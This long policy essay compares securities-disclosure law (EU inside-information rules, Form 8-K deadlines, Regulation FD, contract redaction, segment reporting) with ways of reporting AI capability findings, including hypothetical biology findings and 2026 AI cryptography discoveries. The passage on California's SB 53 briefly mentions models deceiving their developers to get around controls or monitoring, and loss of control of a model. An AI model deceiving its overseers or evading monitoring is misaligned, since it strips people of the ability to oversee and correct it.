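The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2026) defines a protracted process as a series of actions, steps or decisions taken over time, at least partly by the company itself, to achieve an intended result. Training an AI model fits this definition well.

A hypothetical developer listed in Paris starts training a model on March 1. On April 10, its testers try the half-trained model and find that it helps novices with a dangerous biological task. Training ends on May 20. A full evaluation confirms the finding on June 30, and on July 15 the board decides to release the model with extra safeguards. In this example, news of the finding would move the share price.

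Under the old rule, the April result could already have been inside information, and the developer would have had to publish it or justify a delay. Under the new rule, the duty to publish depends on which event is final. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) list 35 protracted processes with their final events, but AI training isn't among them. For an unlisted process, the company chooses the final event. It can rely on similar entries, and must be able to explain its choice if the regulator asks.

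The developer could compare the run to clinical trials of a medicine, where the final event is the end of the trials. It would then have to publish after the evaluation ends on June 30. If it instead compared the run to a corporate reorganization, the final event would be the board's decision, and it could wait until July 15. A third entry, for products that need official approval, sets the final event at the application, but AI laws require no such application. The clinical-trial comparison seems the closest because the test result is what matters in both cases. But a drug trial normally follows a written plan with a fixed end, while a developer can nearly always add another test to an evaluation.

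One could also argue for publishing in April. The steps of a protracted process lead to an intended result, and nobody intended the model to help with the biological task. The finding could therefore be a separate event, much as an unexpected death in a drug trial might be. The regulation doesn't settle this, so the developer's lawyers could defend any of the three dates.

The developer might also have to disclose news promptly because of its earlier announcements. Suppose it had announced a June release and learned in April that it would miss the date. It could not delay publishing this, because the news would contradict its last announcement. Interviews, podcasts and social media posts by its official representatives also count as announcements, which matters because AI executives often talk about upcoming models.

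Waiting for the final event makes sense for investors, who might otherwise trade on an early step that comes to nothing. A safety official has more reason to want the April result, because thieves can steal a half-trained model and the developer's staff may already be using it. If the finding turns out to be wrong, the official has lost some time, but no one has traded shares on it. A capability law could require a short confidential notice of the April result and a full report after the evaluation. A first report triggered by the decision to release would come too late, or not at all if the developer never releases the model.

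### Trading before the news comes out

The insiders at Texas Gulf Sulphur had all winter to trade on undisclosed information. *The 8-K Trading Gap* (Cohen, Jackson and Mitts, 2015) studies insider trading in the four business days between an event and its 8-K, using more than 15,000 filings and almost 43,000 insider transactions from 2004 to 2014.

Mondaq reports that insiders' trades in this gap could have beaten a broad market index by about 0.4 percentage points on average, and that their direct purchases of shares could have beaten it by about 1.6 points. Insiders were also more likely to buy shares on the open market when their company was about to announce an agreement with a customer or supplier. Apart from insiders' trades, the researchers found that buying shares on the day a company signed an agreement and selling them just before it published the news would have earned an abnormal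 return of about 0.35%.

The study did not show that anyone had broken the law. According to Mondaq, the researchers also warned that they had not established what caused the pattern or shown that the 8-Ks made the trades profitable. Insiders may buy for other reasons, and some of the events may not have been material. Still, the purchases before new agreements are hard to attribute to chance.

The House of Representatives voted 384 to 7 in January 2020 for a bill to address the gap, according to Mondaq, but it did not become law. When the SEC created the cyberattack item, it refused to ban trading while a company decides whether an incident is material, arguing that insider-trading law already applied and that the time before publication was short. The second argument is weak because the four days begin only once the company has decided. In the September hack example, insiders would have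 had 23 days to trade.

In the imaginary training run, 96 days pass between the April finding and the decision to release. Dozens of researchers might know the result, and some might own the company's shares. Keeping the finding confidential that long may be right for safety, but a listed developer should bar those researchers from trading its shares until the finding is public or no longer matters to the price.

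### The clocks in AI laws

The main AI laws already contain deadlines for event-driven reports, and some are shorter than the SEC's:

| Rule | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
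| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | The new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days after learning of the model's role, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office |
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Four business days after deciding that an incident is material | The public |

The EU code gives companies 2 days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm, such as harm to people's health. This first report can be brief. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

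California gives a developer 15 days from when it discovers the incident, so the developer can't postpone the deadline by taking longer to judge the incident's importance to investors. In the September example, the deadline would have been September 23, before the company decided that its incident was material. A developer still has to recognize that what happened meets the legal definition, which leaves some room for delay.

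These deadlines mostly cover things that have gone wrong. SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, unauthorized access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, count only if they result in death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth, which is the closest to a capability finding, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This kind doesn't require an injury, but it excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it.

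In California, therefore, a developer does not have to report an incident when a controlled trial shows that its model can help an amateur make a pathogen. The finding may appear in the next quarterly summary or in the transparency report at release. Theft of the model's weights would become a reportable incident only once somebody was hurt. The EU code would require a report within 5 days of the theft. It would not require an incident report for the trial result, which belongs in the developer's report on the model.

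One provision of the EU's AI Act comes closer to a capability trigger. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the amount of training computation at which the Act presumes systemic risk, or of learning that it will. Developers plan this computation in advance, so the notice can arrive before training ends. But the Commission learns from it only that the model is large, not what it can do.

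### What a capability trigger would need

A capability may stay hidden until someone tests for it, whereas a cyberattack or an injury is often discovered without anyone looking. A duty to report findings would therefore give developers a reason not to test, so the law would also have to require tests at set points, such as before staff begin to use a model for their own work and again after any large increase in its training.

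The reporting deadline should run from a date in the developer's records, such as the day a test result came in, rather than the day managers decided the result mattered. An official who suspected delay could ask for the records, but would find it hard to prove when managers made that decision.

Early results will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a developer must report any model that at least doubles untrained people's success rate, as in the earlier biology example. In a small trial, volunteers using the model succeed 2.3 times as often, but there are so few of them that the true figure could easily be 1.5. The developer will want to repeat the trial, which may take weeks. It could send a notice within 72 hours with the result, the number of volunteers and a list of who has access to the model, then send a full analysis within 30 days. If the second trial doesn't confirm the finding, the developer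 can withdraw the notice. Officials should keep provisional notices separate from confirmed ones, since the SEC had to do this five months after Item 1.05 took effect.

Postponing a confidential notice would rarely be justified, but there may be good reason to delay publication, because criminals could learn from a public report which model to steal. Item 1.05 offers a reasonable rule for delaying publication, under which an official outside the company decides on any delay and each delay expires unless the official renews it. For AI, the official would have to act faster than Peirce expected the Attorney General to act, or the law could let the company hold back publication for a few days while its request is pending.

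## Fair-disclosure rules and selective sharing

Companies rarely tell everyone their news at once. Lawyers and bankers hear it early, and until 2000 American companies often privately warned favored stock analysts about the next quarter's profits. Insider-trading law limits what people may do with important information before it is public, and Regulation FD, the SEC's fair-disclosure rule, limits whom a company may tell without also telling the public.

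AI developers sometimes give dangerous findings to only a few recipients, because publishing them would help criminals. The recipients may still profit from knowing early.

### Disclose or abstain

Under the Texas Gulf Sulphur case, an insider with material non-public information must either disclose it or abstain from trading. In practice, most employees must abstain because they have no authority to publish their company's secrets.

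The ban also covers outsiders who misuse somebody else's secret. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), James O'Hagan, a partner in a law firm, learned that one of the firm's clients was preparing a bid for Pillsbury, a food company. He bought Pillsbury shares and options and made more than $4.3 million. He owed no duty to Pillsbury's shareholders, but the Supreme Court held that secretly trading on the client's information was fraud on the firm and its client. Lawyers call this misappropriation. This rule matters for AI because a finding about one company's model can move the price of another company's shares.

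Tips were harder to police. In *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), a former officer of an insurance company told an analyst that the company was a fraud, and the analyst told clients, who sold their shares. The Supreme Court held that an insider who passes on a tip breaks the law only if the insider benefits personally. The former officer had not broken the law, because he had wanted to expose the fraud rather than to benefit himself. An executive who warns an analyst about weak profits usually gets nothing obvious in return, and the SEC later acknowledged that many lawyers therefore thought such warnings were legally safe.

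### Whom a company may tell

Regulation FD closed this gap in October 2000. The SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), the release that adopted the rule, describes two abuses. Investors who heard the news early traded at the expense of those who didn't, and managers used private information to reward friendly analysts and shut out critical ones.

The fair-disclosure rule covers a listed company's senior officials and anyone else who regularly talks to market professionals or shareholders on its behalf. An engineer who leaks a test result in breach of a duty to the company does not count as speaking for the company. If a senior official told the engineer to leak the result, the official is responsible.

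It then matters who is listening:

| Recipient | Must the company also tell the public? |
|---|---|
| Stockbroker, analyst, fund manager | Yes, unless they agree to keep the information confidential |
| Shareholder who could foreseeably trade on the information | Yes, with the same exception |
| The company's own lawyer, banker or accountant | No, because they already owe the company a duty of trust |
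| Customer or supplier | Generally no |
| Journalist | Generally no |
| Government agency | Generally no |

The SEC first proposed that Regulation FD cover disclosures to anyone outside the company. It narrowed the rule after hearing that this would interfere with ordinary dealings with customers, suppliers, business partners and regulators. As a result, a company can tell a government agency something that would move its share price without having to disclose it publicly under Regulation FD. The original rule also exempted credit-rating agencies, but the current text in eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure* no longer includes that exemption.

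If a company deliberately gives material information to a covered recipient, it must publish the same information simultaneously. A disclosure is deliberate if the speaker knew, or was reckless in not knowing, that the information was both material and non-public. If the disclosure was unintentional, the company must publish within 24 hours of a senior official learning of it and recognizing its importance, or by the next opening of the New York Stock Exchange, whichever is later. A company that discovers an unintentional disclosure on Friday evening therefore has until Monday morning. Companies can publish through a Form 8-K, a press release or an open webcast.

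The rule uses the ordinary test of materiality. The SEC refused to write a fixed list of material subjects, but it named "new products or discoveries" among those that companies should check carefully. A company may give an analyst an immaterial detail, even if it completes a picture the analyst has assembled alone, but it may not share a material fact by breaking it into pieces that seem immaterial.

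Many companies and lawyers warned that executives would stop talking to outsiders. The SEC responded by barring private lawsuits based on the rule alone and by promising not to punish honest mistakes about materiality. To punish a misjudgment, the SEC would have to show that no reasonable person in the speaker's position would have made the same judgment.

### Three cases

The software company Siebel Systems was the first to fight a Regulation FD case in court, and it won. On April 30, 2003, its chief financial officer, Kenneth Goldman, told investors at two private events that business activity was "good" or "better" and that the list of expected sales was growing. Some attendees or their associates soon bought large amounts of Siebel shares. The SEC argued that Goldman had contradicted the chief executive's gloomier public remarks that month, which had tied the company's prospects to the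 economy.

In *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Siebel Systems, Inc.*, Judge Daniels (2005) read the full transcripts of the disputed remarks rather than the SEC's excerpts, and dismissed the case. According to Treasury & Risk (2005), Daniels wrote that the SEC's approach would force company spokespeople "to become linguistic experts". The decision protects executives from lawsuits over an adjective, but it also leaves them room to signal optimism or pessimism in private. It might well protect an AI executive who tells a fund manager that the next model looks "really good".

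In March 2016, AT&T learned that falling smartphone sales would leave its revenue below analysts' forecasts for the third quarter in a row. According to the SEC (2022), three investor relations executives then called analysts at about 20 firms and gave them internal sales figures. The analysts cut their forecasts, and AT&T beat the new average when it reported in April. Debevoise (2022) adds that the executives allegedly passed off some internal results as published forecasts. AT&T had told the executives in its training materials that this kind of information was material.

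Both sides asked the judge to decide the case without a trial, and the judge refused. AT&T settled three months later, in December 2022, and admitted nothing. It paid $6.25 million, the largest penalty in any Regulation FD case, and the three executives paid $25,000 each. AT&T's penalty was small for a company of its size, and the settlement came more than six years after the calls.

A post that anyone can read may still count as selective disclosure. On July 27, 2023, a public relations firm for the betting company DraftKings posted on the chief executive's personal X and LinkedIn accounts that the company was seeing "really strong growth" in states where it already operated. DraftKings had not yet published its quarterly results or told investors to look for company news on those accounts. It had the posts removed soon afterwards, but this did not satisfy the rule because some people had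 already read them. DraftKings published the information to all investors only a week later, with its results, and in September 2024 it agreed to pay $200,000.

### Public statements or silence

Companies that could no longer guide analysts privately could lawfully guide either everyone or no one. Early evidence supported the SEC's rule. *Regulation FD and the Financial Information Environment* (Heflin, Subramanyam and Zhang, 2003) found that companies published many more forward-looking statements about earnings after the rule took effect. Share prices before an earnings announcement were also closer to their level after it, which suggests that investors were at least as well informed as they had been before the rule.

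Companies varied widely around the average. In *Private Earnings Guidance and Its Implications for Disclosure Regulation*, Wang (2007) studied companies that had probably given private guidance before the rule. Some replaced it with public guidance, while others stopped giving guidance altogether. Those with much to lose to competitors were more likely to stop. Identifying these companies involved some guesswork, since outsiders can't observe private guidance, but the result makes sense because a company might trust 20 analysts with its plans and still not want its competitors to read them.

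*SEC Regulation Fair Disclosure, Information, and the Cost of Capital* (Gomes, Gorton and Madureira, 2007) found that the cost of raising money also rose for small companies after the rule, especially those with complex information to explain. In all these studies, the effects of Regulation FD are hard to separate from those of the dot-com crash, because the rule arrived as the boom was collapsing.

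Frontier developers have complex findings and a great deal to lose to competitors, so they resemble the companies that lost most or stopped disclosing under fair-disclosure rules. If a law required them to publish whatever they told an outside evaluator, many would probably tell the evaluator less.

### Telling a few people first

Computer security has long used the opposite order from Regulation FD. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately and publishes later, often after 90 days, so that the maker can fix the flaw before criminals learn of it. Early proposals for AI reporting took a similar approach.

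*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed different disclosures for different audiences. Only governments would receive commercially sensitive details of how a developer trains and uses its models, including current and upcoming training runs. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, incident reports and descriptions of safeguards. A developer would receive other developers' reports only if it contributed its own, which would give it a reason to join.

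The paper acknowledges that information about safeguards overlaps with commercially sensitive information. A technique for making a model follow instructions is a safeguard, but it also makes the model more useful, so a developer could plausibly call it commercially sensitive and withhold it from everyone except the government.

Kolt and colleagues wanted government recipients to have good information security, technical competence, legal authority and independence. These criteria address whether a recipient can protect and use the information. Now that Anthropic and SpaceX have listed, it also matters more whether a recipient could trade on that information.

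### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company did not release it publicly. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organizations access so they could find and fix flaws in their software. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

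Regulation FD did not apply because Anthropic was still a private company. Even if it had applied, it would probably have made little difference, because the rule generally doesn't cover disclosures to customers or business partners, such as organizations using a model to secure their software.

The participants could still have gained from early access. Suppose an engineer at one participating organization used the model to find a serious flaw in a program that another listed company sells. The engineer could bet against that company's shares before anyone announced the flaw. If the engineer had promised to use the finding only for repairs, the bet would look much like O'Hagan's purchases of Pillsbury shares. The participants also had a lead of about two months over competitors whose software may have had similar flaws, which could be worth more to a security company than any trade.

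Simultaneous publication would have defeated the purpose of the program, because attackers would have learned of the flaws at the same time as the people trying to fix them. A fairness rule could require a developer to publish its criteria for choosing participants and let others apply. A hospital software company should not be excluded because it buys its AI from another developer. The rule could also prohibit participants from using the model for unrelated products during the restricted period, and require them to promptly report flaws to the maker of the affected software.

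### Government access before release

An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would let the US government examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. An agency testing a model during that period may learn that the model is much better than investors expect, or that a safety problem will delay its release. Either discovery could move the share prices of the developer, its competitors and its chip suppliers.

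Regulation FD doesn't treat the agency as a covered recipient, so the only protection for other investors is the ban on insider trading. The STOCK Act of 2012 confirms that this ban applies to federal officials, but enforcing it is harder. TRACE International's *Questions Mount Over an Investigation of Oil Futures Trades* (2026) describes bets of more than $500 million on falling oil prices shortly before President Trump postponed strikes on Iranian energy sites in March. A trade of nearly $1 billion came just before a ceasefire announcement in April. The timing doesn't prove that an official leaked information, but it casts doubt on the assumption that government secrets never reach traders.

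A government can also use early disclosure to its own advantage. The National Security Agency (NSA) protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, so a flaw that a developer reports for repair may also be useful for spying. The United States already has an interagency process for deciding whether to reveal a software flaw or keep it secret for intelligence work. Findings from AI models could go through the same process, with a deadline for telling the people who need to make repairs.

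Fairness between developers also matters. Officials will see unreleased models from several competitors and must not share one company's results with another. An agency can also give one developer an advantage without leaking anything, by testing its model for two days and a competitor's for 30. Publishing the average testing time, without the results, would help expose this unequal treatment.

### The cryptography findings

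On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer government standards designed to resist quantum computers.

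Part of the news was already public. On Wednesday, December 2, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a separate notice that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Late that day, eight technology companies urged organizations to upgrade their encryption. Seven of the eight are publicly traded, according to MarketWatch's *Cybersecurity stocks jump and bitcoin slumps* (2026).

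That night the chief executive of one of them, Matthew Prince of Cloudflare, called the findings a "big deal" on X after a briefing. Sabin (2026, *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again*) reports that Prince also suggested they were worse than breaking RSA-2048, a widely used encryption standard, and later deleted that post.

Bitcoin fell by more than 10% on Thursday, to less than $51,000, its lowest price since August 2024 (Tangermann, *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse*, 2026). Cryptocurrencies as a whole lost about $200 billion in 24 hours that week. Fear about encryption was one cause, but CoinDesk also pointed to transfers from very old bitcoin wallets and talk of higher interest rates, according to Crypto With Block's *Bitcoin Plunges on NSA Quantum Warning* (2026), and bitcoin had already hit a two-year low in November. Most of the fall came before the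 companies' joint statement. Bitcoin then rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, but lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

Anyone who knew about the findings before December 2 could have bet against bitcoin or bought shares in cybersecurity companies. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that those shares soared that week. The possible traders include researchers at both developers, officials, and employees of any company briefed early.

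Regulation FD covers very little of this. It does not apply to OpenAI, which is private, or to what Anthropic told the government. It might apply if Anthropic gave material information about itself to Amazon or Google, which own nearly 15% and about 14% of its shares (Dina, 2026, *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*). Even then, a confidentiality agreement would remove the duty to publish. The rule does not help bitcoin holders, because it covers a company's information about itself or its securities, and no company issues bitcoin.

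Insider-trading law goes further than fair-disclosure rules. American regulators have generally treated bitcoin as a commodity, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission has an anti-fraud rule that can cover trading on a misappropriated secret. To apply it, investigators need to know who had the secret and when. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on November 19, the day the company listed, and outsiders can't tell whether the discoveries came before or after those sales. This is a drawback of withholding the dates, but it isn't evidence that anyone misused the findings, which may not have been material to Anthropic's shares. The companies could give regulators the dates in confidence, along with a list of everyone who knew.

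Publishing the methods would have been reckless, but a fairness rule could still have required the companies to issue a short public statement before briefings spread beyond the people who needed to act. If Regulation FD's 24-hour limit had started with Prince's posts on Wednesday night, the companies would have had to respond by Thursday night. They responded on Saturday morning. Sabin argues that by then alarming interpretations had spread in the absence of a statement. An earlier statement might have prevented some of the panic, but the market responded only briefly to the one the companies did issue, which suggests that vague reassurance has limited effect.

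More detail would have helped both bitcoin holders and attackers. Bitcoin uses elliptic-curve mathematics to prove that an owner has authorized a payment, and the statement didn't indicate whether the weaknesses affect that mathematics. Attackers could have concentrated on other systems if the companies had ruled out elliptic curves, but if the companies had cleared only the other systems, they would have revealed that elliptic curves were affected.

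### What an AI rule could borrow

The most useful part of Regulation FD for AI may be its attention to who receives information. A law on disclosing AI capabilities could list permitted recipients by role: government agencies responsible for dealing with the danger, evaluators (including those who work inside a developer), and companies that must fix a flaw. The developer would record what it shared with each recipient, when and why, much as EU companies list the people who hold inside information. Such a record would have been valuable after the cryptography findings, even if only regulators could see it.

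Recipients should promise in writing both to keep the information confidential and not to trade on it. An explicit ban on trading would have avoided much of the legal argument in the SEC's case against the investor Mark Cuban. In 2004 Cuban sold his shares in an internet company after its chief executive told him in confidence that the company planned a share sale, and so avoided a loss of more than $750,000. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2009, reasoning that a promise of secrecy did not include a promise not to trade. An appeals court revived the case, and a jury cleared Cuban in 2013.

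The trading ban should cover more than the developer's own shares. A finding about cryptography could affect bitcoin, banks and security companies, while a finding about drug discovery could affect a competitor of the laboratory that receives it. Banning all trading would make it hard to recruit evaluators, so the developer and the recipient could agree on a short list of affected assets for each sensitive finding. A general ban on trading on the information would cover any assets the list missed.

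A duty to respond to leaks and false reports would need to go beyond Regulation FD, which does not require a company to answer rumors started by others. The New York Stock Exchange, however, expects listed companies to respond to rumors that move their share price. For AI, the duty could begin when a senior official at the developer learns that a permitted recipient has leaked a finding, or that a false account of a finding is causing serious public alarm. The developer would then have 24 hours to publish what it safely could, including whether people need to do anything.

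Sometimes even a short correction would help attackers, as it might have in the elliptic-curve case. Delaying the correction could then require outside approval, as delaying a cyberattack report does. But an official who has helped keep the secret from the start may have their own reasons to continue, so a second agency should review any long delay.

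## How securities law protects information that would help competitors

A listed company's competitors can read everything it files. Securities law protects facts that would help them through several narrow provisions rather than a general exemption. Some let the company decide what to hold back, and others require an official's agreement. Only some leave a visible gap in the published document, so readers may not know that anything is missing.

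### Silence and delay

An American company can often protect a discovery by saying nothing about it, because it must disclose a material fact only when a rule requires it. Texas Gulf Sulphur relied on this while it bought the land around its drill hole. Managers decide to stay silent without asking anyone, and the public sees nothing until the company must make a filing that covers the subject.

How much competitive information securities law protects depends on what the forms require companies to disclose. For decades, the SEC's rule on describing a business covered a new product only if the company had already made it public. A sentence in the rule also made clear that companies did not have to disclose non-public information that would hurt their competitive position. The SEC dropped that sentence when it rewrote the rule in 2020. Under the current version, a company should describe the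 status of its efforts to develop new products if that is material to understanding its business. An AI developer can still keep its description short, since "we are training more capable models" is true and gives competitors no useful information. If the developer also boasts about how safe those models are, it may have to add the facts needed to keep the boast from misleading investors.

In the European Union, by contrast, a company must publish inside information promptly unless it qualifies for a delay. In 2016 the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, gave examples of interests that justify a delay, including that of a company that has developed an invention and would endanger its intellectual property rights by announcing it. The company decides for itself whether to delay and tells its national regulator only after publishing. In some countries it must explain its reasons only if the regulator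 asks. If a rumor becomes accurate enough to show that the information has leaked, the company must publish as soon as possible.

The Australian Securities Exchange lets a company withhold information only if it meets three conditions. The information must fall into one of five categories, which include trade secrets and unfinished proposals or negotiations. It must still be confidential, and the exchange can decide that it no longer is. A reasonable person must also not expect the company to disclose it. Even when all three conditions are met, the exchange can demand information if it thinks investors are trading on a false impression of the company.

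Delayed disclosure suits information that needs to stay secret only for a limited time. Merger talks eventually end, and a company can usually announce an invention safely once it has applied for a patent. But AI developers tend to protect their training methods by keeping them secret, so a developer could keep giving the same reason for delay until its competitors had worked out the method. A regulator could reasonably reply that the developer should publish the result and withhold only the method.

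### Contracts with gaps

American companies must file their material contracts as exhibits to their reports and registration statements. Competitors and suppliers would like to read the prices in them, so the SEC lets companies redact some terms.

Until 2019, a company had to apply for this permission, which the SEC calls confidential treatment. The procedure still exists, although most companies no longer use it. According to the SEC's *Confidential Treatment Applications Submitted Pursuant to Rules 406 and 24b-2* (2019), the company files the contract with the sensitive passages missing and marks each gap. It also sends the SEC a complete copy on paper, with an application that must:

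- identify the exemption it relies on under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone request records from federal agencies;
- justify how long the passages should stay secret;
- explain in detail why investors do not need them;
- consent to the SEC sharing them with other agencies and Congress.

Staff call the company with any questions. If the answers satisfy them, they post an order granting the request. Otherwise they may deny it, and the company can then ask the SEC's commissioners to review the denial. Orders typically last no more than ten years.

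In the 2018 fiscal year, the SEC received 1,239 requests for confidential treatment and granted 1,188. The staff could ask a company to restore some redacted passages before approving the rest, so these figures don't show how much the staff cut from the original requests.

The SEC decided that the burden of the paperwork outweighed its benefit, so since April 2019 companies have been able to redact information from most contracts and explain why only if the staff ask. *Guide to Maintaining the Confidentiality of Commercially Sensitive Information in Agreements* (Breheny, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The company states on the first page that it has left out information that is not material and that it treats as private. It puts brackets wherever text is missing and mentions the redactions in the list of exhibits. It does not have to send the SEC the full contract.

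The staff choose some contracts to check and write to each company for an unredacted paper copy. If they doubt that a passage qualifies for redaction, they ask the company to justify it. A company that can't may have to file a new version with fewer redactions.

Two advocacy groups, the Council of Institutional Investors and Public Citizen, objected that companies would redact far more once they no longer had to apply for permission. The SEC answered that the legal limits on redaction had not changed and that its staff could still question any redaction. How well this safeguard works depends on how often the staff use it. Outsiders can count the checks because the staff's first and closing letters appear on EDGAR, but the exchanges in between stay secret. If a company has to restore a passage, readers can find it by comparing the two versions of the contract. The SEC does not require a note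 explaining the change, partly because a note might make the passage seem more important than it is.

The test also became easier to meet. In 2019 a company could redact a term only if publishing it would probably cause competitive harm. That year the Supreme Court held in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* that commercial information can be "confidential" under the Freedom of Information Act without proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The SEC then dropped the competitive-harm requirement from its own rule, as Troutman's *SEC Eliminates "Competitive Harm" Requirement for Confidential Treatment of Material Contracts* explains. Since March 2021, a company has needed to show only that the term is not material and that the company customarily and actually treats such information as private.

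This change favors secretive companies. A developer that routinely keeps everything about its computing contracts private can satisfy the second condition, whether or not a competitor could use the details. Materiality is now the only serious limit, and the SEC staff's stated position on it is strict. A company may not omit material information from a contract even if it has always kept that information confidential.

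The materiality limit can be awkward when readers are able to do arithmetic. Suppose an AI developer agrees to pay a cloud company $20 billion over five years for the use of 500,000 chips. The total is material, so the developer has to publish it, and it redacts the price per chip. But if the contract still shows the number of chips, a competitor can work out the price:

$20 billion ÷ 500,000 chips ÷ 5 years = $8,000 per chip per year.

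The developer also has to hide the number of chips, but an investor might consider that number material because it indicates how much computing power the company will have. The staff would have to decide which consideration matters more, and under the SEC's rule the investor's need takes priority.

### Totals instead of details

Financial statements protect sensitive information by combining individual figures into totals. A single figure for research and development gives competitors little idea of what a company spent on any one project. The company usually doesn't have to apply for confidentiality or omit anything from its filing, because the rules require only the total.

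An international accounting standard, IAS 37, lets companies go further. It covers both provisions, which are sums set aside for probable future losses, and losses that are only possible. Suppose a developer using international standards expects to pay $300 million to settle a copyright lawsuit. If it publishes that figure, the plaintiffs will treat it as the least they should accept. The standard therefore allows a company, in "extremely rare cases", to leave out information that would seriously prejudice its position in a dispute. The company must still describe the general nature of the dispute and say that it has left information out and why. The $300 million still reduces its reported profit, but readers see it only as part of a larger total. Managers decide whether to leave the information out, and auditors check that decision.

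American accounting rules have no matching exemption, although they often let a company describe a lawsuit without giving the amount it has set aside. They also require a company to report the revenue and profit or loss of each segment (a part of the business whose results top managers review separately) above a certain size, even if competitors would learn which of its businesses make money.

A segment is large enough to require separate reporting if it passes any one of three 10% tests, based on revenue, profit or loss, and assets. Suppose a group earns $40 billion in revenue, and its AI segment brings in $3 billion of that and loses $6 billion. Its other segments are all profitable and earn $8 billion in combined profit. The AI segment fails the revenue test, with 7.5% of the total. For the second test, the company compares the segment's loss with 10% of either the combined profits of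 its profitable segments or the combined losses of its loss-making segments, whichever is larger. The $6 billion loss exceeds 10% of $8 billion, or $0.8 billion, so the group can't hide an expensive AI program in its overall results.

Many companies asked for an exemption when the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that writes American accounting standards, adopted these rules in 1997. The board refused because it thought an exemption would allow widespread noncompliance. Almost any company can argue that a competitor would like to see its margins, and an auditor would struggle to disprove it. The board also pointed out that single-product companies already published much the same information about their whole business, so a large group would be no worse off than they were. The international board that later adopted a similar standard added that competitors usually have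 more detailed sources than a company's accounts.

The American board did make concessions, letting companies combine similar segments and dropping plans to make them report research and development spending by segment. In 2023, however, it began requiring companies to disclose each segment's significant expenses if top managers regularly receive those figures. If the head of an AI segment reports its computing costs to the chief executive every month, competitors may eventually see those costs too.

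The board's main reason for refusing an exemption applies strongly to AI. Nearly every capability finding depends on some technique a developer would rather keep private, so an exemption for competitive harm could allow developers to withhold most of what a disclosure law is meant to reveal. The argument about single-product companies is weaker for AI because it depends on competitors having to publish similar facts about themselves, and a state's AI law may not cover every developer that reads the reports.

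### Government secrets

Some information is secret because the government wants it to be. eCFR's *Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy* gives the text of Rule 171, which bars companies from including classified information in a registration statement or prospectus. A company that thinks its material may be classified must send it to the responsible agency before filing. The company then files a written statement from the agency in place of the omitted material. The public learns from this statement that the information is classified or that the agency is still deciding, so the company can't simply declare the information classified itself.

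Section 13(b)(3) of the Exchange Act allows more secrecy, but it covers less than its label as a "national-security exemption" suggests. It dates from 1977, when Congress was about to require listed companies to keep accurate books and internal accounting controls. A document from that April, preserved by the SEC Historical Society (1977), warned that a company might break the new law if it left classified work out of its records or disguised it in statements to its accountants. Congress therefore excused companies from the new bookkeeping duties when they cooperate with an agency on a national-security matter.

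The exemption requires a specific written directive from the head of the agency, acting under presidential authority. The directive must set out the facts that justify it, and it expires after a year unless the agency head renews it in writing. Each year the agency sends a summary of its directives to the intelligence committees of Congress, but the public sees neither the directives nor the summary. In May 2006, President George W. Bush assigned his part in the process to the Director of National Intelligence in a memorandum published in the Federal Register, *Assignment of Function Relating to Granting of Authority* (2006).

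Neither provision lets a company declare its own discovery a national secret. The government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. It usually could not classify a result from a developer's own tests of its own model, though it might be able to classify one from joint tests with an agency. The annual expiry of directives would be worth copying for AI, since a finding that is dangerous to publish now may be common knowledge within a year.

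### When the important fact is the useful one

In their required filings, companies generally must disclose material facts even if competitors benefit, and in return they may withhold details that investors don't need. Companies can keep material facts secret for a time by staying silent or delaying disclosure, and the rules make deliberate exceptions for disputes and classified work. Otherwise, competitive harm alone rarely justifies withholding something important.

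This trade-off is tolerable because investors and competitors usually want different facts. An investor wants to know that a developer has committed $20 billion to computing, while a competitor would rather know the price per chip. Both can want the same fact, such as segment results, but publishing it mainly harms the company's shareholders, who also benefit from honest accounts.

Information about AI capabilities is more often useful to both regulators and competitors than information in securities disclosures. Suppose a developer spends $2 million training an existing model on records of laboratory work. In a controlled trial, the share of untrained volunteers who complete a dangerous biological task rises from 10% with the old version to 30% with the new one. A safety official would want to know the result, the cost and the general method, because a cheap method means other developers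 could soon produce the same danger, perhaps by accident. Criminals, and competitors who want better biology models, would want the same information.

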